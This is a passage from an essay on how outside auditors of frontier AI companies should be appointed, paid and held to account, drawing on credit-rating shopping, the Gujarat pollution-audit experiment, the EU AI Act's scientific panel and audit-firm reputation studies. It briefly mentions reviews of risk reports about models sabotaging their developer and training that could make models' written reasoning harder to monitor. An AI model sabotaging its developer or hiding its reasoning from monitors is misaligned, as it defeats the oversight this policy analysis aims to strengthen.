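Former employees of AI companies are an awkward case because they know the most about the companies and have the closest ties to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. The obvious way to abuse this rule is to appoint a lead auditor as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Partly for that reason, they also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, and they cite evidence that signatures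 have improved financial audits. That idea comes from the case for named reviewers, but someone who prefers institutions can accept it and still want the person who signs to be backed by a firm.

They also want auditors to keep records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work. Auditors would ideally write down their questions and criteria for success before seeing any results. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections and the auditor's response would both go on record. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. An individual could adopt most of these habits, though few people reviewing a risk report in their spare time would.

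Common standards can lead to box-ticking. US inspectors of financial audits have repeatedly complained that auditors follow procedures and miss larger problems, and a company that knows the checklist can work on passing it instead of reducing risk. But looser standards make lenient verdicts easier to defend, which encourages companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Standards also tend to take years to change, which is too slow for AI systems that change within months.

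Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. They would also require each certificate to specify the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse when either changes in an important way. They admit there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. This seems the right approach, but it gives up some of the consistency that made standards attractive, because two competent auditors may well disagree about whether a new method still serves the old goal.

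### Judging the auditors

Few readers can tell a good AI audit from a bad one, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or computer security. Organisations could gain accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still contribute in limited roles, so that the field can train newcomers.

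They want an overseer for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and fine or strike off bad auditors. To check an audit, it might have a second auditor redo it with the same access. The government would approve its standards, and people from outside both the AI and audit industries would hold a significant share of the seats on its board. Named reviewers have no such overseer, so one who gets a verdict badly wrong may lose readers' trust but can keep publishing verdicts.

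The PCAOB's recent history shows that such an overseer needs protection too. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has removed four of the board's five members. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), the PCAOB had already survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. Its budget for 2026 is $362.1 million. An overseer that does its job well can apparently also make itself look unnecessary. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argues that inspectors have been finding fewer deficient audits and suggests that this may justify a smaller budget and staff.

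Brundage and colleagues propose giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, to guard against capture by any one of them. That would help, but the governments would have to agree on how to supervise an industry in which they compete.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a simpler version of this arrangement. A federal official would license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The bill has sponsors from both parties and went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. Licensed verifiers would instead assess whether each very large developer has a safety framework that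 is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. Fathom, the advocacy group that Freedman runs, stresses that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor.

Licensing competing verifiers is a reasonable answer to slow standards. However, the verifiers might compete by being lenient, so the system depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences. If only two or three organisations can do the work, revoking one licence could leave developers with almost nobody to verify them.

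### Too few auditors

That shortage may be the hardest objection to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR lists fewer than thirty technical staff. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, also contributed substantially to Redwood's review of OpenAI, according to Shlegeris, so the individual and institutional reviews discussed here draw partly on the same people.

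Institutes seem to find it easier to raise money than individual reviewers do. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through a single philanthropic programme (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, far more than any individual reviewer could raise. That would pay for about seventy AAL-2 audits at the cost Brundage and colleagues suggest, though METR also plans to spend it on research and on investigating incidents.

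METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. AVERI's first $7.5 million, by contrast, included money from AI company employees, The Decoder reported. Brundage and colleagues want research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit.

They suggest finding more people by training academics, including graduate students, to work on audits part-time, and by having large professional services firms team up with small specialist institutes. They take some comfort from the history of product testing, where demand for safety marks eventually produced enough laboratories. But they report that a few large organisations dominate that industry because sharing equipment and accreditations across many products is cheaper. AI auditing could easily develop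 the same way.

Concentration has some advantages. An institute that works with several developers can compare them and help one adopt a good safeguard from another. METR's report on four companies would have been much harder for four separate auditors to write. But if most people rely on METR, a flaw in its methods distorts what they believe about every company it assesses. The May attack showed that METR's security also matters to all of those companies.

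Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors, partly to avoid a single point of failure. They also want funders to measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Measuring this for the most confidential evidence would require a developer to give at least two institutes the access it now tends to negotiate with one institute at a time.

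## The view that appointment and payment matter more

Developers can deal with one institute at a time because they alone decide who gets access. People who hold the third position think this control is likely to sway both a named reviewer and an audit firm. Both know which verdict the company would prefer, and a different one might lose the reviewer an invitation or the firm a client.

This worry arose as soon as outsiders began reviewing risk reports. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, both documents went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged comments. One commenter discussing the review online thought this process could give a reasonably accurate picture of current risk, as long as companies and their staff don't brazenly lie. The commenter was less sure it would work once the risks were large and the people involved faced more pressure.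 An especially large threat, in the commenter's view, was that a company might then pick a bad or biased reviewer.

METR takes no fees from AI companies, so fees can't be the whole problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that assessors who want access to future models may feel pressure to soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to.

There have been too few AI assessments to measure how strong this pressure is. Credit ratings and pollution audits provide better evidence, because researchers have seen what happened when someone else paid the same judge.

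### How ratings shopping works

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. The borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, describe the resulting tension between investors, who want accurate ratings, and issuers, who want high ones so they can borrow more cheaply.

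Credit rating agencies used to charge investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. Verdicts on AI companies have the same problem, because they are most useful when anyone can read them, but then few readers have a reason to pay.

Issuers who pay can also shop around. They ask several agencies for an opinion and publish the ones they like. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low. With a single agency, the errors average to zero. But if an issuer gets independent opinions from two agencies and publishes the higher one, the published rating will be too high three times out of four, and the average error will be half a step in the issuer's favour. With three agencies, the average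 error is three-quarters of a step.

The bias grows when what is being rated is hard to judge, because honest opinions then differ more. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex securities lead to more shopping for ratings and more biased ratings. Safety claims about frontier models are among the hardest things companies now ask outsiders to assess, so a developer that could sound out several reviewers in private would probably find a favourable one without corrupting anybody.

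Shopping also tempts agencies to be dishonest. In a model that Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published in 2012, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer buys the rating. An agency that inflates the rating gets the fee now but risks losing future business if investors find out. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, and competition between agencies makes the problem worse.

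Issuers can't always shop for ratings, however. Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds that companies sell to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this because the companies publish their accounts. Issuers of structured products, such as securities built from bundles of mortgages, can avoid an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency would need. AI developers can similarly withhold evidence from reviewers. Mowshowitz could review Anthropic's public risk report without an invitation, but he would have needed one to review the confidential evidence.

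### When issuers began to pay

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's ratings as a benchmark to test whether S&P's ratings changed when it switched.

While S&P charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

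Starting in 1974, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the issuer's credit was weak and a better rating was worth more. If S&P had simply been correcting earlier ratings that were too harsh, the increases would not have been limited to these bonds.

The effect was modest. In a summary of the research, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. This is some of the clearest evidence for the third position, because S&P had the same name and reputation to protect before and after the switch. It also suggests that a judge may bias its verdicts slightly when someone else starts paying it,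 in ways a reader of any single verdict would never notice.

### When a third agency arrived

Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P, to test whether more competition improves credit ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how the two older agencies behaved when facing more or less competition.

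Their ratings got worse in three ways as Fitch's share rose. They became more generous. An increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one firm in five, or one in nine once the researchers controlled for differences between firms. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe investments. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

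Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that a good reputation became less valuable. An agency gives up easy profits today to protect its future profits, which a new competitor reduces. Investors are also slow to discover inaccurate ratings, since agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, though, and something else might have affected both its growth and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. They also ran a test that predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) adds further controls for this problem, and it seems safest to treat the causal claim as unsettled. Research on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*,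 which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

Macey argued that a bad reputation can put a firm out of business only where there is competition, which seems to contradict Becker and Milbourn's account. The two can be reconciled if the effect of competition depends on who chooses the judge. Becker and Milbourn note that competition seems to help among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice. Competition lets readers drop a careless judge if they make the choice, but it lets the company being judged drop a strict one if the company does. More AI auditors would therefore bring both benefits and drawbacks while developers choose them.

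### The 2008 crisis and other paymasters

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to large numbers of mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Many banks and funds relied on these ratings, partly because regulations told them to. Payment by issuers was one cause of the bad ratings, but the agencies also misjudged the housing market, their analysts could hope for jobs at the banks they rated, and investors found it hard to sue them.

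Griffin and Tang's study of that period compared two teams inside a single agency, one that worked with customers to produce ratings and another that monitored the securities afterwards. Both teams had the same brand, so the comparison separates the effect of commercial pressure from that of the agency's name. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

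Having investors pay instead isn't necessarily better, because an investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that people rating a company tend to give ratings that suit their client's investment, though less so when the company's other investors are sophisticated enough to notice. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business, but thinks critics are wrong to assume that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate. That seems right, because an agency may still have little incentive to work hard even if it doesn't benefit from favouring anyone.

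### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the third position comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution levels to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to redesign these audits and test the new design over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

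The old system already had many of the safeguards people propose for AI audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

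The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules.

| | Usual audits | Audits under the new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
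| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants still under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, almost three-quarters, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

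The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors working under them still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Although each firm had a single reputation, it reported more honestly at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at plants that had hired it. The difference was at least as large as in the full comparison, so the new rules did not work merely by attracting better auditors.

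Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

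### Which part made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. Strictly speaking, their results are evidence only of the combined effect of all four changes.

They do offer some evidence on the parts. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports jumped at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying for accuracy. No similar jump occurred at the other plants, so the bonuses probably helped, although the researchers did not randomise them. The evidence that repeat measurements mattered on their own is weaker. After the colleges' surprise visits to plants under the old rules, the auditors of those plants became more accurate, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees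 alone would have done much, because without checks auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to their clients.

They also explain why the parts depended on one another. Central payment would not have stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one. Repeat measurements would have been a weak deterrent if auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do an honest audit for a fee that doesn't cover the cost of the work.

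The experiment therefore supports a broader claim than the third position usually makes. Changing who appoints and pays the judge can make a dishonest system fairly honest, at least when someone also checks the judge's work against the truth. That condition is hard to meet in AI. In the experiment, a college could return to a factory chimney ten days later and repeat the same pollution measurement. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will sabotage its developer, so a second assessor could repeat particular tests but not check the overall verdict. Paying assessors for accuracy is harder still, because the events they are asked about are rare.

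### Other ways to appoint and pay AI auditors

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for most AI assessments today. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, or large customers in sensitive fields such as health care. It recommends none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

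A pooled fund is closest to what was done in Gujarat. Each developer would pay a set amount into the fund, whatever its auditors concluded, and someone else would distribute the money. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. But a fund only prevents an auditor's fee from depending on its verdict. METR already achieves this by refusing companies' money, and Anthropic could still decide whether to give it access. If developers could choose their own auditors from an approved list and send the bill to the fund, lenient auditors would still get the most work.

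Someone other than the developer would therefore have to assign the auditor as well. That was easy in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do much the same job. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and some specialise in one kind of risk, so a lottery would often produce an auditor without the right skills. Yearly rotation would also waste the months an auditor spends learning how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. A regulator could, for example, assign a lead auditor for three years and prevent the developer from dismissing it early.

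Assignment also fails if the developer can withhold information from an auditor it doesn't want. A pollution auditor can take a sample from the drain, but an AI auditor needs passwords, documents and answers to questions from the developer. The rules would have to specify what the auditor can access as well as who the auditor is.

Insurers have a commercial reason to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they charge too little for a policy. This could work well for ordinary harms, such as financial losses from a faulty AI product, but it works less well for catastrophes. An insurer that has agreed to pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. Insurers would therefore have the least reason to pay for a careful look at the largest risks, which are the ones that most concern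 METR and readers of its reports.

A government can pay for assessments of catastrophic risk and require companies to cooperate. But governments also want their countries' AI companies to succeed, and they may put pressure on an auditor whose findings embarrass them. Dividing the roles would make such pressure less effective. If one body raised the money, another assigned the auditors and a third checked their work, a developer or a minister would have to influence all three to be sure of a favourable verdict.

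### Verdicts that nobody has to act on

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think outside evaluation is useful only if the law forbids companies to build or release systems that evaluators find dangerous. Without such a law, they argue, evaluators do free testing for the companies and lend them credibility. Evaluators also shift the burden of proof onto the public, which has to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. These critics add that evaluators depend on the companies for access and share staff and friends with them.

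In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should think it had audited either model. It added that it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

Defenders of evaluation reply that relevant laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. They also think legislators will find it easier to require audits if competent auditors are already working.

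The Gujarat results give the critics some support. Honest reports led to cleaner factories mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the owners. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit could expect little punishment and did not clean up.

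Evaluation without legal force can still achieve something, so critics who dismiss it entirely go too far. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that outside assessors recommended for gpt-oss. During the 2025 sabotage review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that could make its models' written reasoning harder to monitor. These were useful corrections to problems that the companies were willing to fix. A voluntary system gives much less protection when the fix would delay an important release, which is also when a company has most reason to want a friendly judge.

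### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act combines public appointment with some legal force by providing for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the members, and developers have no say. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish a declaration of their interests and take no instructions from anyone. They serve as individuals, which shows that a public authority can appoint people as well as firms.

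The panel can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so, and it can require access to the model. It can then order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and it can impose fines.

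The Commission holds all the binding powers. It can decline to act on an alert, and panel members can't enter a company on their own authority. This protects developers from a single overconfident expert, but a cautious Commission could leave the panel with little to do. A company can't replace a panel member it dislikes, though it can lobby the officials who decide how to respond to the panel.

In 2025 the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places on the panel, for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it will use them when the panel issues a warning.

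## Shared and personal reputations

Members of the EU's scientific panel serve under their own names, while METR's staff work under METR's name. Economists have built several models to compare how much reason each arrangement gives people to do careful, honest work. Most of these models are about companies that sell goods or audit accounts. But like the customers in these models, readers of a safety verdict can't see how carefully anyone worked, so they judge by earlier work under the same name.

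### What a large firm has to lose

An auditor who already knows a client's business can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and keeps part of the saving as profit. The client can take that profit away by changing auditors, which gives the client some power over the verdict. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor's other clients weaken this power. If the auditor hides one client's problems and someone finds out, the others may leave too, and the auditor would lose the profits it expected from them. An auditor with hundreds of clients has more to lose this way than one with three, and depends less on each client.

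By the same reasoning, readers should put more trust in an institute that assesses every large developer than in a reviewer whom one company has invited once.

But DeAngelo's argument treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice one partner often decides whether to report an awkward problem, and that partner bears only a small part of the firm's loss if the truth comes out.

### A partner and a lone reviewer

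The numbers in this example are invented. A partner at an audit firm finds a serious problem in a client's accounts. Reporting it would probably lose the client, and with it the partner's bonus. Call the partner's private gain from concealment *g*, the chance that someone later discovers the concealment *p*, the firm's total loss in that case *L*, and the number of partners who share the loss equally *m*. A partner who cares only about money will conceal the problem if

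*g* > *p* × *L* / *m*

Suppose a partner in a 500-partner firm would gain $300,000 by concealing a problem, with a 10% chance that it is discovered and the firm loses $1 billion. Each partner's share of that loss would be $2 million, or $200,000 on average given the 10% chance. Concealment therefore leaves the partner $100,000 better off on average. It costs the other 499 partners a combined $99.8 million on average, so they would pay their colleague to report the problem if they knew about it.

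A reviewer who works alone might have a reputation worth $2 million and stand to lose a $50,000 fee by reporting the problem. Concealing it would again cost $200,000 on average, so this reviewer is better off reporting it.

That looks like a victory for named reviewers, but the partner and the reviewer stand to lose exactly the same amount. The reviewer is more honest only because the temptation is smaller. Slightly different numbers reverse the result:

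| Who decides | Gain from concealment | Chance of discovery | Own loss if discovered | Average loss | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 500 partners | $300,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Concealment |
| Lone reviewer with one small fee | $50,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Reporting |
| Lone reviewer who hopes for five more jobs | $300,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Concealment |
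| Lone reviewer whose mistakes rarely come to light | $50,000 | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | Concealment |
| Partner who would also lose a job worth $2 million | $300,000 | 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | Reporting |

The example also shows why size alone doesn't make a firm honest. If the firm doubles to 1,000 partners and has twice as much to lose, each partner's share of the loss is still $2 million. The larger deposit in DeAngelo's argument affects the partner's decision only if the firm can pass the loss on to whoever caused it, for instance by dismissing them. Alternatively, the firm could split the profit from every client equally among all 500 partners, so that no partner would gain much by protecting any one client.

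The row with a 2% chance of discovery is probably the most relevant to AI. If a reviewer carelessly agrees that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the model causes none, nobody learns from this that the reviewer missed something. Shared and personal reputations are both weak incentives when readers so rarely find out who was wrong.

### Names that outlive people

Someone who is about to retire has little reason to fear losing a good name. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, addressed this problem by separating the name from the person who uses it. If each seller works for only one period and buyers must pay before they can judge the goods, every seller does best to cheat. But if a seller owns a name that can be sold to a successor, and buyers trust only names with clean records, cheating destroys the name's resale value, so even a seller about to retire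 has a reason to be honest.

Kreps's argument fits a commercial audit firm, whose partners own it, much better than it fits the institutes that now do most of this work. METR, for example, is a nonprofit, so nobody can sell a share in it, just as a retiring professor can't sell her reputation to a younger reviewer.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which customers don't notice when a name gets a new owner, and proved that good names can never go only to good owners. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their names when they retire, but that the trade in names may reduce what a good reputation earns them while they work.

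An institute changes in a similar way when its staff turn over, even though nobody sells anything. A reader who admired METR's first review of Anthropic can't assume that the same people wrote the fifth. Naming each report's authors would help, and an institute can do that while keeping its shared name.

### Free-riding and inherited blame

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) asked why workers in a firm protect a reputation they share. His example is a car buyer who doesn't know which worker built the car and so pays according to the maker's general record. One worker's carelessness barely affects that record, so each worker is tempted to save effort and rely on everyone else's. In Tirole's model, workers resist this temptation only because the firm may find out and dismiss them.

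Workers have more to lose from being dismissed by a firm with a good name, because customers pay the firm more and its jobs are worth more. The same person may therefore work carefully at a respected firm and carelessly at a disreputable one. Tirole also points out that a firm could not build a reputation for quality if nobody inside it could observe what individual workers did. An institute's name is therefore a good reason to trust its verdicts only if somebody there checks the work and acts on what they find.

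Tirole's other main result is that newcomers suffer for what earlier members did. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 30% of a profession's members are always honest, 10% never are, and 60% are self-interested and do whatever benefits them most. Each year a tenth of the members leave, and newcomers replace them in the same proportions. If a person has ever cheated, clients have a 30% chance of finding out, and they give people sensitive work only if they are at least 75% sure of honest treatment. One year all the self-interested members cheat, and they keep cheating afterwards because they already have a record of it. Even if every self-interested newcomer is honest, clients won't give sensitive work to people with clean records again until the tenth year.

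Newcomers who expect nine years of suspicion may well decide that honesty isn't worth the trouble, which would make the suspicion permanent. Tirole thinks a firm in this position might have to dismiss its whole staff, including the honest employees, to recover its reputation. If METR published a disgraceful review, some of the damage would fall on people it hired afterwards, whereas a reviewer who works alone can ruin only their own reputation.

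### When a shared name gives stronger incentives

The theory so far suggests that people who share a reputation become lazier unless somebody watches them. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) describes conditions in which sharing a reputation makes people work harder.

They imagine two drivers at a limousine company. Customers read reviews of recent rides before they pay, and the company decides whether the reviews name the driver. A competent driver can give a good ride by trying, while an incompetent one never can. Suppose customers start out 80% confident that each driver is competent, and a competent driver who tries almost always succeeds.

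If reviews name the driver, one good ride proves that the driver is competent. Another good ride can't raise the customer's confidence any further, so the driver is tempted to take it easy for a while. If reviews don't name the driver, one good ride proves only that the company employs at least one competent driver. After a second ride, the customer is about 94% confident in whoever turns up if the ride was good, but only slightly more than 50% confident if it was bad. That difference gives the drivers a reason to keep trying.

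Each driver can also free-ride on the other's future work, and this matters more the further ahead the drivers look. Neeman and colleagues therefore find that a shared name tends to work better when the drivers are impatient. In this example, it also works better if customers already think most drivers are competent. If customers think most are incompetent, drivers must build reputations from nothing, and separate names give them more reason to do so.

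But auditing differs from driving because a lazy auditor who approves the accounts of an honest company is still right. One bad failure therefore reveals much more about an auditor than a long run of correct verdicts. Neeman and colleagues also studied a case closer to this, in which a competent firm that tries never fails. The result is then reversed, so a shared name works better when customers expect most firms to be incompetent, and separate names work better when they expect most to be competent. If that applied to AI, institutes would have the advantage while few evaluators had proved themselves, and named reviewers would gain it as the field became trusted. It would be unwise to rely on this, because passengers know at once whether they had a good ride, but readers of a safety verdict may never know whether it was good.

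According to Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, a shared name can also help when its members are too small to build reputations separately, because customers see more of their combined work. A reviewer who publishes one verdict a year is in that position. But adding members also increases free-riding. Nocke and Strausz (2023), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, weigh this against the extra information and derive a best size for a brand.

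### Arthur Andersen

Enron was not too big a client for Arthur Andersen as a whole to lose, although the reader of Shlegeris's notes who compared AI assessors to Andersen said it was. Enron's payments to Andersen in 2000, roughly half of them for consulting, came to about $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The account mattered much more to the Houston office that handled it. On DeAngelo's theory, Andersen had strong reason to be strict, but the people closest to the client had much less reason, as in the invented example.

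Baylor Magazine's *Crisis In Confidence* recounts that Enron disclosed more than $1 billion of misstatements in October and November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. Prosecutors indicted the firm on 14 March, and within months it had stopped auditing listed companies.

Researchers still dispute how much of the damage in Andersen's collapse came from lost reputation, although the case seems to prove that a disgraced auditor loses everything. The accounting researchers Chaney and Philipich studied the share prices of 284 other Andersen clients over the three days from 10 January. The companies lost an average of about $37 million each in value, or more than $10 billion in total, and clients of the Houston office did worse than the rest. Investors appear to have stopped trusting Andersen's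 audits.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offer a more mundane explanation. Oil prices fell sharply on those days, and Andersen's clients, especially in Houston, were more exposed than other auditors' clients because of the industries they were in. Nelson and colleagues also found little sign of a reputation effect after two other events in the scandal. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, did connect falls in clients' share prices to the quality of Andersen's audits. By the time of the indictment, however, investors also had reason to worry that Andersen would collapse and be unable to pay damages if they sued.

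Andersen's clients were slow to leave. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, cite a finding that 95% of the companies that switched away from Andersen did so after the indictment, when the firm might not have survived anyway. Andersen had problems with three other audits before Enron, and eventually settled the resulting claims for $27 million (Waste Management), $110 million (Sunbeam) and $217 million (the Baptist Foundation of Arizona). It had lost some clients before Enron's problems came to light, but far too few to threaten the firm.

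Many of Andersen's clients then followed their old audit teams to new firms. Macey would presumably see this as evidence that individual auditors' reputations had become separate from their firm's. Staying with the same team may also just have been cheaper than explaining the business to new auditors.

### Germany and Japan

To separate reputation from the fear of lawsuits, researchers have looked for scandals in countries where investors could recover little or nothing from an auditor. One was the 2002 accounting scandal in Germany at ComROAD, a recently listed company audited by KPMG.

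In *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients fell by 3% around the events of the scandal, after adjusting for market movements. Shares fell further at companies that probably had a greater need for a good audit. An unusual number of clients also left KPMG that year. Most were small and recently listed, like ComROAD, so KPMG may have been dropping clients that looked risky, as Skinner and Srinivasan point out.

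Their own Japanese case is more informative. ChuoAoyama was one of the largest audit firms in Japan and belonged to the international network of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In April 2005 its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors. The three later pleaded guilty, which surprised others at the firm.

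ChuoAoyama lost almost no clients during the year of the searches and indictments, going from 471 listed clients to 469. Then in May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended most of its work for two months, and PwC announced that it would split the firm. By the next count, ChuoAoyama and its two successors together had 362 clients. Almost 24% had gone elsewhere, while other large Japanese audit firms usually lost around 1% a year.

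Skinner and Srinivasan give good reasons to think these clients were worried about quality. The regulator timed the suspension to begin after the busy season, most people expected the firm to survive, and no more clients left between its return to work in September and a new scandal in December. Larger and faster-growing companies were the most likely to leave, and they have the most to gain from convincing investors that their accounts are sound. But the suspension also made leaving easier, because clients were supposed to find a temporary auditor anyway, and bad news alone had not been enough to make them leave.

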